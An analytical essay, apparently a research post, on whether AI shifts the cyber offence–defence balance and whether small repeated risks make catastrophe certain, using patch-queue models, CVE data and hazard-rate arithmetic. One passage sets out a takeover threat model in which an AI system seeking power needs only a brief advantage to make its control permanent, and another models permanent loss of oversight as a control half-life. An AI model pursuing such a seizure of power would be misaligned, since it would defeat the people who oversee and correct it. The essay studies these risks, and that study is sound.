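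Even on the optimistic estimate, the danger may not have passed. If both sides independently found 75 per cent of 1,000 flaws, attackers would hold 188 zero-days, compared with 250 at the peak. The true number would probably be lower, because two sides using the same AI model tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw that both have found is no longer a zero-day. How much lower depends on three further assumptions.

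### Whether the stock of flaws is finite

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves that repeated testing eventually removes every flaw from a finite list. The proof assumes that each remaining flaw has at least some fixed chance, ε, of being found in every round, that every repair works and that no later change undoes it. The paper is about attacks on AI systems, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document, but the proof applies to any finite list of flaws.

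If there are N flaws, the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. With 1,000 flaws and an ε of 1 per cent, about 1,150 rounds are enough for defenders to be 99 per cent sure they have removed them all. That is three years of daily rounds or 22 years of weekly ones.

If the list keeps growing, the theorem becomes much weaker. Defenders still repair every flaw eventually, but there may never be a day when no flaws are open. For example, suppose two new flaws appear every day and defenders repair one a day, oldest first. They repair the thousandth flaw on day 1,000, when another 1,000 are open. The system can therefore get less safe every day even though defenders eventually repair each flaw.

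Whether real software resembles the finite list depends on how many flaws new code contains. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (CSO, 2026) that AI-written programs are generally full of vulnerabilities today, but he expects new software to favour defenders if AI tools find and repair flaws before release. Attackers would then turn to other weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and employees they can deceive, whose supply is not finite in the same way.

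### Whether both sides have equal tools

If the two sides find different shares of the flaws, attackers hold 1,000 × (attackers' share) × (1 − defenders' share) zero-days. A head start therefore helps defenders greatly. If they have found 75 per cent of the flaws while attackers have found 1 per cent, attackers hold only two or three zero-days. Anthropic gave defenders a head start by restricting access to Mythos Preview, but widely available models have recently lagged leading ones by only months.

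Defenders may make less use of AI than attackers even if both have access to the same models. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a September 2026 warning from Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A company cannot let an AI system change its servers without checking the result, because a bad change might stop the business. An attacker who breaks someone else's server has less to lose. If attackers found 75 per cent of the flaws and defenders only 50 per cent, attackers would hold 375 zero-days, more than they could ever hold if both sides found the same share.

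### Whether defenders fix what they find

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone repairs it and they install the repair. If each side finds a share p of the 1,000 flaws, they have 1,000p² in common. Attackers can use any of these that stay open, in addition to their zero-days. The table shows the total number of flaws attackers can use.

| Share of flaws each side finds | All found flaws fixed | 30% stay open | 50% stay open |
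|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 90 | 93 | 95 |
| 50% | 250 | 325 | 375 |
| 75% | 188 | 356 | 469 |
| 90% | 90 | 333 | 495 |
| 99% | 10 | 304 | 500 |
| 100% | 0 | 300 | 500 |

If 30 per cent of found flaws stay open, attackers can still use 300 flaws when both sides have found everything. That is down from a peak of only 357, so the later advantage to defenders almost disappears. If half stay open, better searching helps attackers at every stage.

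Publishing flaws makes matters worse, because attackers no longer have to find them. Suppose attackers know 1 per cent of a program's flaws, and defenders find and publish 100, of which 30 stay unpatched on many users' machines. Attackers could use about one of the 100 before publication and can use 30 afterwards. Publication helps defenders immediately only if the share of flaws that stays unpatched is smaller than the share attackers would have found anyway.

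Many flaws remain unfixed. Schneier points out that cheap internet-connected devices often have no security team, and that some cannot receive updates at all. Large organisations delay updates to test them, and they have good reason to. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. Where nobody can repair the software, defenders may still be able to detect an attack and block it before it reaches the flaw.

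### Repair as a queue

The share of flaws that stays open can change over time. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats known flaws as a queue for repair. The backlog stays under control only if, on average, confirmed flaws arrive more slowly than staff can repair them. AI discovery may bring a sudden rush of old flaws, but the supply of these is finite, so in the long run arrivals depend mainly on how fast new code introduces flaws.

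For example, suppose a company can repair 100 flaws a week, its programmers introduce 50 a week, and a new AI tool finds 10,000 old ones at once. If staff also find the new flaws promptly, the backlog shrinks by 50 a week and is gone in just under four years. If programmers introduce 90 a week, clearing it takes 19 years. If they introduce 110, the backlog keeps growing. The company eventually clears the backlog in the first two cases, but in the second its computers would probably be replaced before all the old flaws were repaired.

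A long queue can also make repair less effective, because overloaded staff are worse at choosing which flaws to repair first. Faghani simulated networks of 260 systems in which AI made discovery eight times as fast. Doubling repair capacity reduced the damage more than weakening the links between systems by 60 per cent, and doing both worked best. With both, attackers still ended up controlling about 62 per cent of the network, weighted by importance. The parameters are illustrative, so the ranking of the measures is more informative than the percentage.

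*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models what happens if AI speeds up everything equally. It treats open flaws as a queue and defines the attack surface as the number in the queue at a given moment. A flaw leaves the queue when defenders patch it or attackers first exploit it.

| Case | New flaws per unit of time | Exploited per unit of time | Share exploited |
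|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.06 | 41% |
| Arrivals, attack and repair 4 times as fast | 20 | 8.24 | 41% |
| Arrivals and attack 4 times as fast, repair unchanged | 20 | 13.23 | 66% |

With equal acceleration, the attack surface does not change, but everything happens four times as fast, so victims suffer four times as many successful attacks each year. A defender who tracked only the number of open flaws or the share exploited would not see this increase. Defenders have to speed up by more than attackers to keep the yearly number of successful attacks constant.

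Extra capacity can achieve this. In another of Yun and colleagues' examples, 100 flaws arrive per unit of time. If defenders can patch 100 in that time, attackers exploit 6.79 of them. If defenders can patch 200, attackers exploit only 0.29. Doubling the capacity cuts successful attacks by a factor of 23 because flaws no longer have to wait for a patch.

Those examples assume that very long repair times are rare. Yun and colleagues also studied 4,410 real flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that long delays were much more common than the examples assume. A few flaws can therefore remain open for years even when the average repair time is short.

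Equal acceleration can also make the outcome qualitatively worse. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models each open flaw as attracting attackers, who attract more attackers. In this model, the average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their effective patching rate (patching capacity minus the arrival rate of new flaws).

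In their example the growth rate is 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and the effective patching rate is 0.20, and each flaw suffers 34 exploits on average. They then double the attackers' ability to attract others and the defenders' rates of discovery and patching, but keep the number of new flaws and the rate at which attackers finish and leave the same. Growth therefore rises to 0.55, discovery to 0.50 and effective patching to 1.20. Discovery is now slower than the attackers' growth, and the average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite.

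No real flaw can be exploited infinitely many times, since only a limited number of machines run the software. The model's average is infinite because rare flaws stay hidden long enough for the number of attackers to become enormous. In a second version of the model, where attackers lose interest over time, the average stays finite. Defenders should strengthen whichever of discovery and patching is slower, which in this example is discovery, since better patching would no longer help.

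### The evidence of autumn 2026

Discovery of flaws has clearly accelerated. By mid-2026, the number entered in the public CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) was 46 per cent above forecast and on pace for about 66,000 for the year, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). Clubic reported that the count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. These figures suggest that p is rising for defenders, but they don't include flaws that attackers find and keep secret. They also depend on who reports flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* links an earlier jump in exploited flaws to companies that began recording many more flaws in WordPress plugins.

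The share of recorded flaws that are exploited has fallen because the number recorded grew faster than the number exploited. In the first half of 2026, 495 flaws showed their first evidence of exploitation, equal to 1.4 per cent of those recorded, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier (VulnCheck, *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*). The Next Web reports that exploited flaws increased by 10 per cent over the previous six months and recorded ones by 45 per cent. The number exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at about 200, as in 2024 and 2025.

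The steady number suggests more strongly than the share does that attackers had not yet turned faster discovery into faster exploitation. However, it covers only the first half of the year, and it counts exploited flaws rather than victims, so a campaign with many victims would barely raise it. Cosandal and colleagues cite a later campaign against the printing software PaperCut, in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents, broke into a real system within four hours and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

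Attackers could also exploit many more flaws than they do now. In 2025 about 4,000 recorded flaws had a "critical" rating, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 flaws of any rating to its list of exploited flaws. If attackers left the rest alone mainly because they lacked time, cheap AI labour could quickly raise the share they exploit.

Evidence on repair is mixed. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, but only 126 had led to published CVE entries by the time of VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported a later count of 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, about 4 per cent of the flaws that reached maintainers had a recorded fix. The low share is a reason for concern about repair capacity,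 but it does not show that attackers can use the other 96 per cent, because Anthropic has not published the details and some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger does not record.

Large software suppliers have greatly increased their capacity to fix flaws. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, patched over a thousand in a month. These counts show that well-staffed teams can speed up repairs to the code they maintain, but not how many customers installed the updates or how many flaws remain.

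Harm to victims is the best evidence about the balance between attack and defence, and that evidence changed during the autumn. On 3 November the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, although experts had not yet seen exploitation of vulnerabilities rise in line with their discovery. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com.

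The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The increase is therefore poor evidence that attackers are finding zero-days faster than defenders are. It better fits the queueing models, in which attackers reach old, unfixed weaknesses faster than organisations fix them. A rise in AI-assisted attacks may also partly reflect existing attackers switching to AI tools, but that could not explain a large rise in total breaches like Japan's.

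None of this shows what share of the flaws has been found. A better test would be for two teams to search the same code independently. If the first team finds 400 flaws and the second finds 500, including 200 of the first team's, then the second team has found half of the first team's flaws. It has probably found about half of all the flaws too, which implies a total of about 1,000. Teams using similar AI models will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low, so their tools should be as different as possible.

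### Why biological defence is harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, and their conditions look harder to meet in biology. A software company can send a fix to every copy of a program within hours, but a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture, and then people have to agree to take it. Scientists designed Covid-19 vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but mass vaccination began only in December.

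Delay does more harm because infections multiply. If cases start at 100 and double every week, there are 1.6 million after 14 weeks and, if nothing slows the spread, more than 6 billion after 26. Even an excellent vaccine may come too late to prevent most of the harm if it takes a year to arrive. Defenders also cannot work through a finite list of flaws, because they cannot list every possible pathogen or redesign the human body to remove its weaknesses.

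Biological defence is easier in one respect, because it does not need to be complete. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, full immunity in two thirds of the population is enough to make an outbreak shrink. Some defences, such as cleaner indoor air and good protective masks, also work without anyone identifying the pathogen first. These can be in place before an attack, so the delay matters less.

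### Whether the balance has ever changed much

Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the offence–defence balance rarely changes, even when technology changes enormously. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet neither hackers nor defenders have won. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable increase in biological attacks. The share of people killed in war each year shows no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013. On this view, anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has to explain why it differs from these earlier technologies.

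The balance may be stable because defenders respond to new threats. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* compares fears of cheap new weapons with old predictions that society would collapse when oil ran short. Those predictions ignored the substitutes that high prices would encourage. Accurate rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, but bodyguards responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, its owner will buy any effective protection that costs less than the carrier.

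This argument holds only if the protection exists and arrives in time. The balance could also shift a long way toward the attacker without any visible increase in destruction. If protecting the carrier costs $5 billion, it might be that no carrier ever sinks, but the defender is spending half a million times as much as the attacker.

*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply to Tabarrok, objects that war deaths do not measure the balance, because wars may be long and deadly when defence is strong, as the First World War was. Territory might be a better measure. The four largest states now hold about 30 per cent of the world's land, far more than any four groups could have held 100,000 years ago, but this trend is ambiguous too, because large states also depend on roads, writing and administration. The reply adds that the deadliest wars have become deadlier since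 1600, and that this matters more to people worried about extinction than the average war does.

Military historians dispute that the balance between attack and defence is stable. A 2021 NDU Press article describes it as constantly shifting under social, economic and political pressures as well as technical ones. War on the Rocks notes that people have also been bad at predicting these shifts. Before 1914, European powers planned for rapid offensives, although machine guns and barbed wire had made defence much stronger. This record is a reason to doubt confident forecasts in either direction, including the forecast that AI will favour defence after 2027.

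The most damaging objection is that, although the balance between attack and defence may be stable in the long run, an AI system trying to take power would need an advantage only once, for long enough to make its control permanent. States usually have to prepare for their enemies to copy a new weapon, which encourages them to develop defences. An AI system might not need defences against its own weapon if that weapon harmed only living things. Many societies were conquered by opponents whose military advantage later disappeared, and most did not regain their independence when it did.

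## Whether a small repeated risk makes disaster certain

Even a small yearly chance of failure is alarming if a single failure could be permanent. The "eventually" argument is that if every year carries some chance of catastrophe, catastrophe must come sooner or later. Rendall (2022) argues in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that anything with a non-zero probability over a finite period is all but inevitable given enough time. Rendall applies this to asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, and concludes that nuclear deterrence cannot last for ever.

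### From nuclear weapons to AI

In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years (Mueller 2018, *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*). Snow reasoned that if enough states made enough bombs, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. He also expected the technology to spread quickly, predicting that 12 countries would be able to make the material for bombs by 1965 (Goldstein and Miller, *Accidental War*).

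In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to inventions in general, comparing technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are useful, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If the urn contains a black ball and people never stop drawing, they will eventually draw it. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" adds a condition that the metaphor lacks. As *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes it, devastation becomes extremely likely "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semianarchic default condition". That condition is a world that has little power to stop dangerous individuals in advance or to make states cooperate, and whose people have very varied motives. The hypothesis therefore allows that better institutions could prevent the disaster.

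The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applies the argument to AI. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compares controlling superintelligent AI to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He says the software would need to be free of bugs on the first try and stay that way for a hundred years or more, while it kept learning and changing itself. He thinks people can keep up for a while, but not indefinitely. Fridman reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance of AI destroying civilisation above 99.99 per cent. When Fridman asked him for that probability, Yampolskiy first asked over what period.

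### Hazard rates and half-lives

The hazard rate is the chance that a disaster happens in a given period, if it has not happened yet. If the hazard is p every year, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − p)ᵗ. The half-life is the time after which this chance has fallen to a half:

half-life = ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 0.69/p.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of disaster within 10 years | Within 100 years | Half-life in years |
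|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | 6.6 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 6,931 |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 693,147 |

Disaster is certain in the long run in every row of the table. Rendall thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. Measured in powers of ten, that includes any risk above 0.01 per cent, so the half-life could still be thousands of years. Rendall accepts that people may solve the problem before a war breaks out if the risk is low enough, but doubts, given the record of the Cold War, that they have that long.

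Engels and colleagues, who measured how well weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones, propose a "control half-life". Suppose that developers rely on such oversight once every τ years, that it fails with probability p each time, and that they lose control permanently if it ever fails. The chance that they are still in control after t years is (1 − p)^(t/τ). If p is 10 per cent and τ is one year, this chance falls to half after 6.6 years. Increasing τ to ten years raises the half-life to 66 years, about as much as cutting p to 1 per cent would.

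This calculation assumes that waiting does not make each attempt more dangerous. But if capability keeps growing during the wait, the gap in capability between the next system and its overseer may be wider. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates *state hazard*, the risk per month of operating a system at a given capability level, from *step hazard*, the risk per unit of capability gained. With safety knowledge held fixed, slower progress leaves total step hazard unchanged but adds state hazard, because systems spend longer at each level. Slowing down therefore helps only if people use the time for safety research, which reduces both hazards.

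In that model the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the whole period. If this chance is 75 per cent, halving H lowers it to 50 per cent, and halving H again lowers it to 29 per cent.

### When the yearly risks have a finite sum

Now suppose the hazard changes from year to year, and call it pₙ in year n. The chance of surviving forever is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)… The product is above zero exactly when the yearly hazards have a finite sum and none equals 1.

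To see why, suppose first that the sum is infinite. Because 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the chance of surviving n years is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)), which shrinks to zero as n grows. If the sum is finite, the risks remaining after some year add up to less than a half. The chance of disaster after that year is at most their sum, so anyone who survives until then has a better than even chance of surviving for ever. The chance of surviving until then is above zero, because it is the product of finitely many numbers above zero.

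For example, if the risk is 10 per cent in the first year and halves each year after that, the yearly risks add up to 20 per cent. The chance of surviving for ever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81 per cent, so the total risk is about 19 per cent. Nearly all of it comes in the first five years.

Disaster can be certain even if the yearly risk falls towards zero. For example, if the risk each year is 10 per cent divided by the number of the year, the sum 10 + 5 + 3.3 + 2.5 + … grows without limit, so disaster is certain.

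| Yearly risk | Disaster within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, then halving each year | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 10%, then falling by a tenth each year | 49% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 10% divided by the number of the year | 26% | 41% | 53% | 100% |
| 0.1% every year | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |

The constant risk of 0.1 per cent makes disaster certain eventually, but it is the safest of the four over a century. The risk that falls by a tenth each year is the most dangerous over that period, even though it leaves a 36 per cent chance of surviving for ever.

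### Whether the hazard has a floor

If the hazard stays above some fixed positive level, however low, its sum over time is infinite and disaster is certain. Assuming this is much stronger than assuming that the risk is never zero. In the halving example, the risk is above zero every year, yet people will probably survive forever.

Yampolskiy's evidence mostly supports the weaker premise. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, and Yampolskiy told Fridman he thought people had made every large language model misbehave. Imperfect control implies some risk each year, but not that the risk stays above a fixed minimum. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has found a comparable law that keeps the failure rate of safeguards above any such minimum.

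Fridman objected that it is a big leap from an unintended output to the death of billions. Yampolskiy replied that the damage from a failure grows with what a system is capable of. This is a better argument because it gives a reason for the hazard to rise, but it includes no estimate of how fast.

*Designing for perpetual control* applies Yampolskiy's argument to machines that keep modifying themselves as they learn. A commenter on the paper replied that human society is also a "perpetual learning machine", so the same logic applies to it. If so, the argument would still apply after people refused to build superintelligent AI, the choice Yampolskiy calls the only way to win, because they would still have nuclear weapons and could still engineer diseases. The case for refusing must then be that the hazard is higher with such AI than without it, which depends on the rates.

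A hazard can also rise without limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which AI speeds up economic growth and nobody reduces existential risk. The hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth raises it by the same amount each year. Extinction is then certain, and the expected time until it happens is

√(π / (2εg))

where g is the growth rate and ε is the strength of the link between consumption and risk. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.01 percentage points a year, the expected time is about 125 years. Growth four times as fast would halve it. The link between consumption and risk is an assumption, however, and it matters in the debate over whether risk will fall.

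### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that technological civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they can destroy themselves but have not yet learned to manage their new powers. He thought that those that survive it become much safer. Toby Ord holds a similar view and puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far or soon. In *High risk, low reward*, he calculates that if the risk is 20 per cent a century, the chance of surviving a perilous period is 64 per cent if it lasts two centuries, 33 per cent if it lasts five and 11 per cent if it lasts ten. The hypothesis therefore requires a short time of perils, because a long one is almost as bad as a permanent one.

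In Thorstad's model, the risk then drops to a low but constant level. If that level is 0.1 per cent a century, the chance of having avoided disaster halves about every 69,000 years, so disaster is still certain in the end. It can be avoided indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling.

An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner shows how the risk might fall over time. In the model, producing consumer goods raises the risk and producing safety lowers it. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions the risk falls exponentially, and humanity has a real chance of lasting billions of years. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspects that this result depends mainly on assuming that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast enough.

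Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis but has three main objections. Most people who think existential risk is high blame technology, not consumption. Safety research can be dangerous, because a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the best amount on safety, but each country would rather let others pay.

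Thorstad also doubts that growing wisdom or space settlement would reduce the risk enough. Even if all countries acted as one, each decision would take account of at most about 20 times as many people as a large country's decisions do now. Settling other planets would protect mainly against natural disasters, which Ord thinks have only a one in ten thousand chance of destroying humanity in the next century. In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), Rendall criticises Thorstad's treatment of settlement but shares the suspicion that humanity's long-run prospects are poor without some "real game-changer".

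Thorstad's objections show that a fall in the risk is unproven, but they don't rule it out. He is also asking whether the risk will fall by the several orders of magnitude needed to make preventing extinction astronomically valuable. Much smaller reductions matter to people alive today. Cutting a yearly risk of 1 per cent by a factor of 20 would lower the risk over a century from 63 to 5 per cent.

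He leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, for example if a single system managed every other risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes in its main calculation that the danger ends once AI surpasses top experts, because an AI still under control could help to align its successors. The hazard is then zero after the transition, so its sum over time is finite. If each generation of AI instead brings a new chance of failure, the sum may be infinite.

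### What could lower or raise the risk from AI

**Learning** lowers the hazard if people correct the causes of small failures before a large one happens. If they halve the remaining risk each year, the total stays finite, as in the example. But they have to survive the failures they learn from, and the lessons have to apply to the next system. If more capable systems double the hazard each year while learning halves it, the hazard stays the same.

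Redundancy can reduce risk even faster. Suppose developers start with one safeguard that fails in 10 per cent of years and add another independent, equally reliable one each year, and that disaster requires all of them to fail together. The yearly risks are 10 per cent, 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and so on, and the total risk over all time is only 11 per cent. But if all the safeguards share a weakness that defeats them together in 0.1 per cent of years, the yearly risk never falls below that level. Disaster is then certain eventually, and the chance of avoiding it at least halves every 700 years.

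**More actors** raise the hazard. Ten developers who each have an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year create a combined risk of about 1 per cent. If the number of developers doubles in the time each one takes to halve its own risk, the combined risk stays about the same. Falling costs therefore matter to Bostrom's argument, because once a dangerous technology is cheap enough, safety depends on the least careful person who can afford it.

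More capable systems could raise or lower the hazard, since they can help overseers and defenders as well as attackers. If capability reaches a ceiling, there is no further step hazard, and the long-run outcome depends on whether people can keep reducing the state hazard of systems at that level.

### What Snow's missed deadline shows

No nuclear weapon has gone off in war or by accident since 1945. If Snow's "certainty" meant a 99 per cent probability within ten years, he was assuming a risk of about 37 per cent a year. Ten years without an explosion are strong evidence against a risk that high, but they do little to show which lower figure is right.

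| Yearly hazard | Chance of no explosion in 10 years | Chance of none in 66 years (1960–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1% | almost zero |
| 10% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |

Mueller concludes that people have either been the luckiest in history or have overstated the risks. He is right if the risk is 10 per cent a year or more. At 1 per cent a year, however, 66 years without a nuclear explosion would take no special luck, since that outcome is slightly more likely than not, and an explosion within the next century would still be more likely than not. Snow's forecast also assumed that nuclear technology would spread quickly. Mueller notes that few countries went on to build weapons, so the forecast may have failed partly because that assumption was wrong.

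With so few data, it helps to calculate how much the record should change someone's estimate of the risk. *WHAT ARE THE ODDS* (2013) argues for using such Bayesian methods to estimate the risk of nuclear war. If someone in 1960 thought that yearly risks of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent were equally likely, then after 66 years without an explosion the odds would favour the lower rate by only about 65 to 35.

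This person's estimate of the next year's risk would have fallen from 0.55 to 0.42 per cent, although the world did not become safer under either hypothesis. The same effect complicates research on AI agents. Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need for the task. Later analyses found that the hazard seems to decline as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards would also show this decline. A falling average is therefore not enough to show that the danger itself is declining.

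The record is even less informative about advanced AI, because it covers only a few years and systems weaker than those that worry Yampolskiy. It also could not include an extinction, because nobody would be alive to record it.

### Permanent vigilance and the next decade

Safeguards have to keep working for as long as a dangerous technology exists. If they hold the annual risk constant but above zero, the chance of having avoided disaster keeps halving, and the level of risk determines only how long each halving takes. Lasting reductions in risk therefore matter much more than temporary ones. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the expected wait for disaster is 100 years. A programme that removes all the risk for ten years and then ends raises this to 110 years, while one that permanently halves the risk raises it to 200.

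The argument gives no probability for any particular decade. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a probability of extinction is uninformative unless its period and assumptions are stated. Constant risks of 0.1 and 10 per cent a year both make disaster certain eventually, but the chance of disaster in the next ten years is about 1 per cent for the first and 65 per cent for the second. A government deciding whether to delay a new AI system needs to know which annual risk is closer to the truth and how much the delay would change it.
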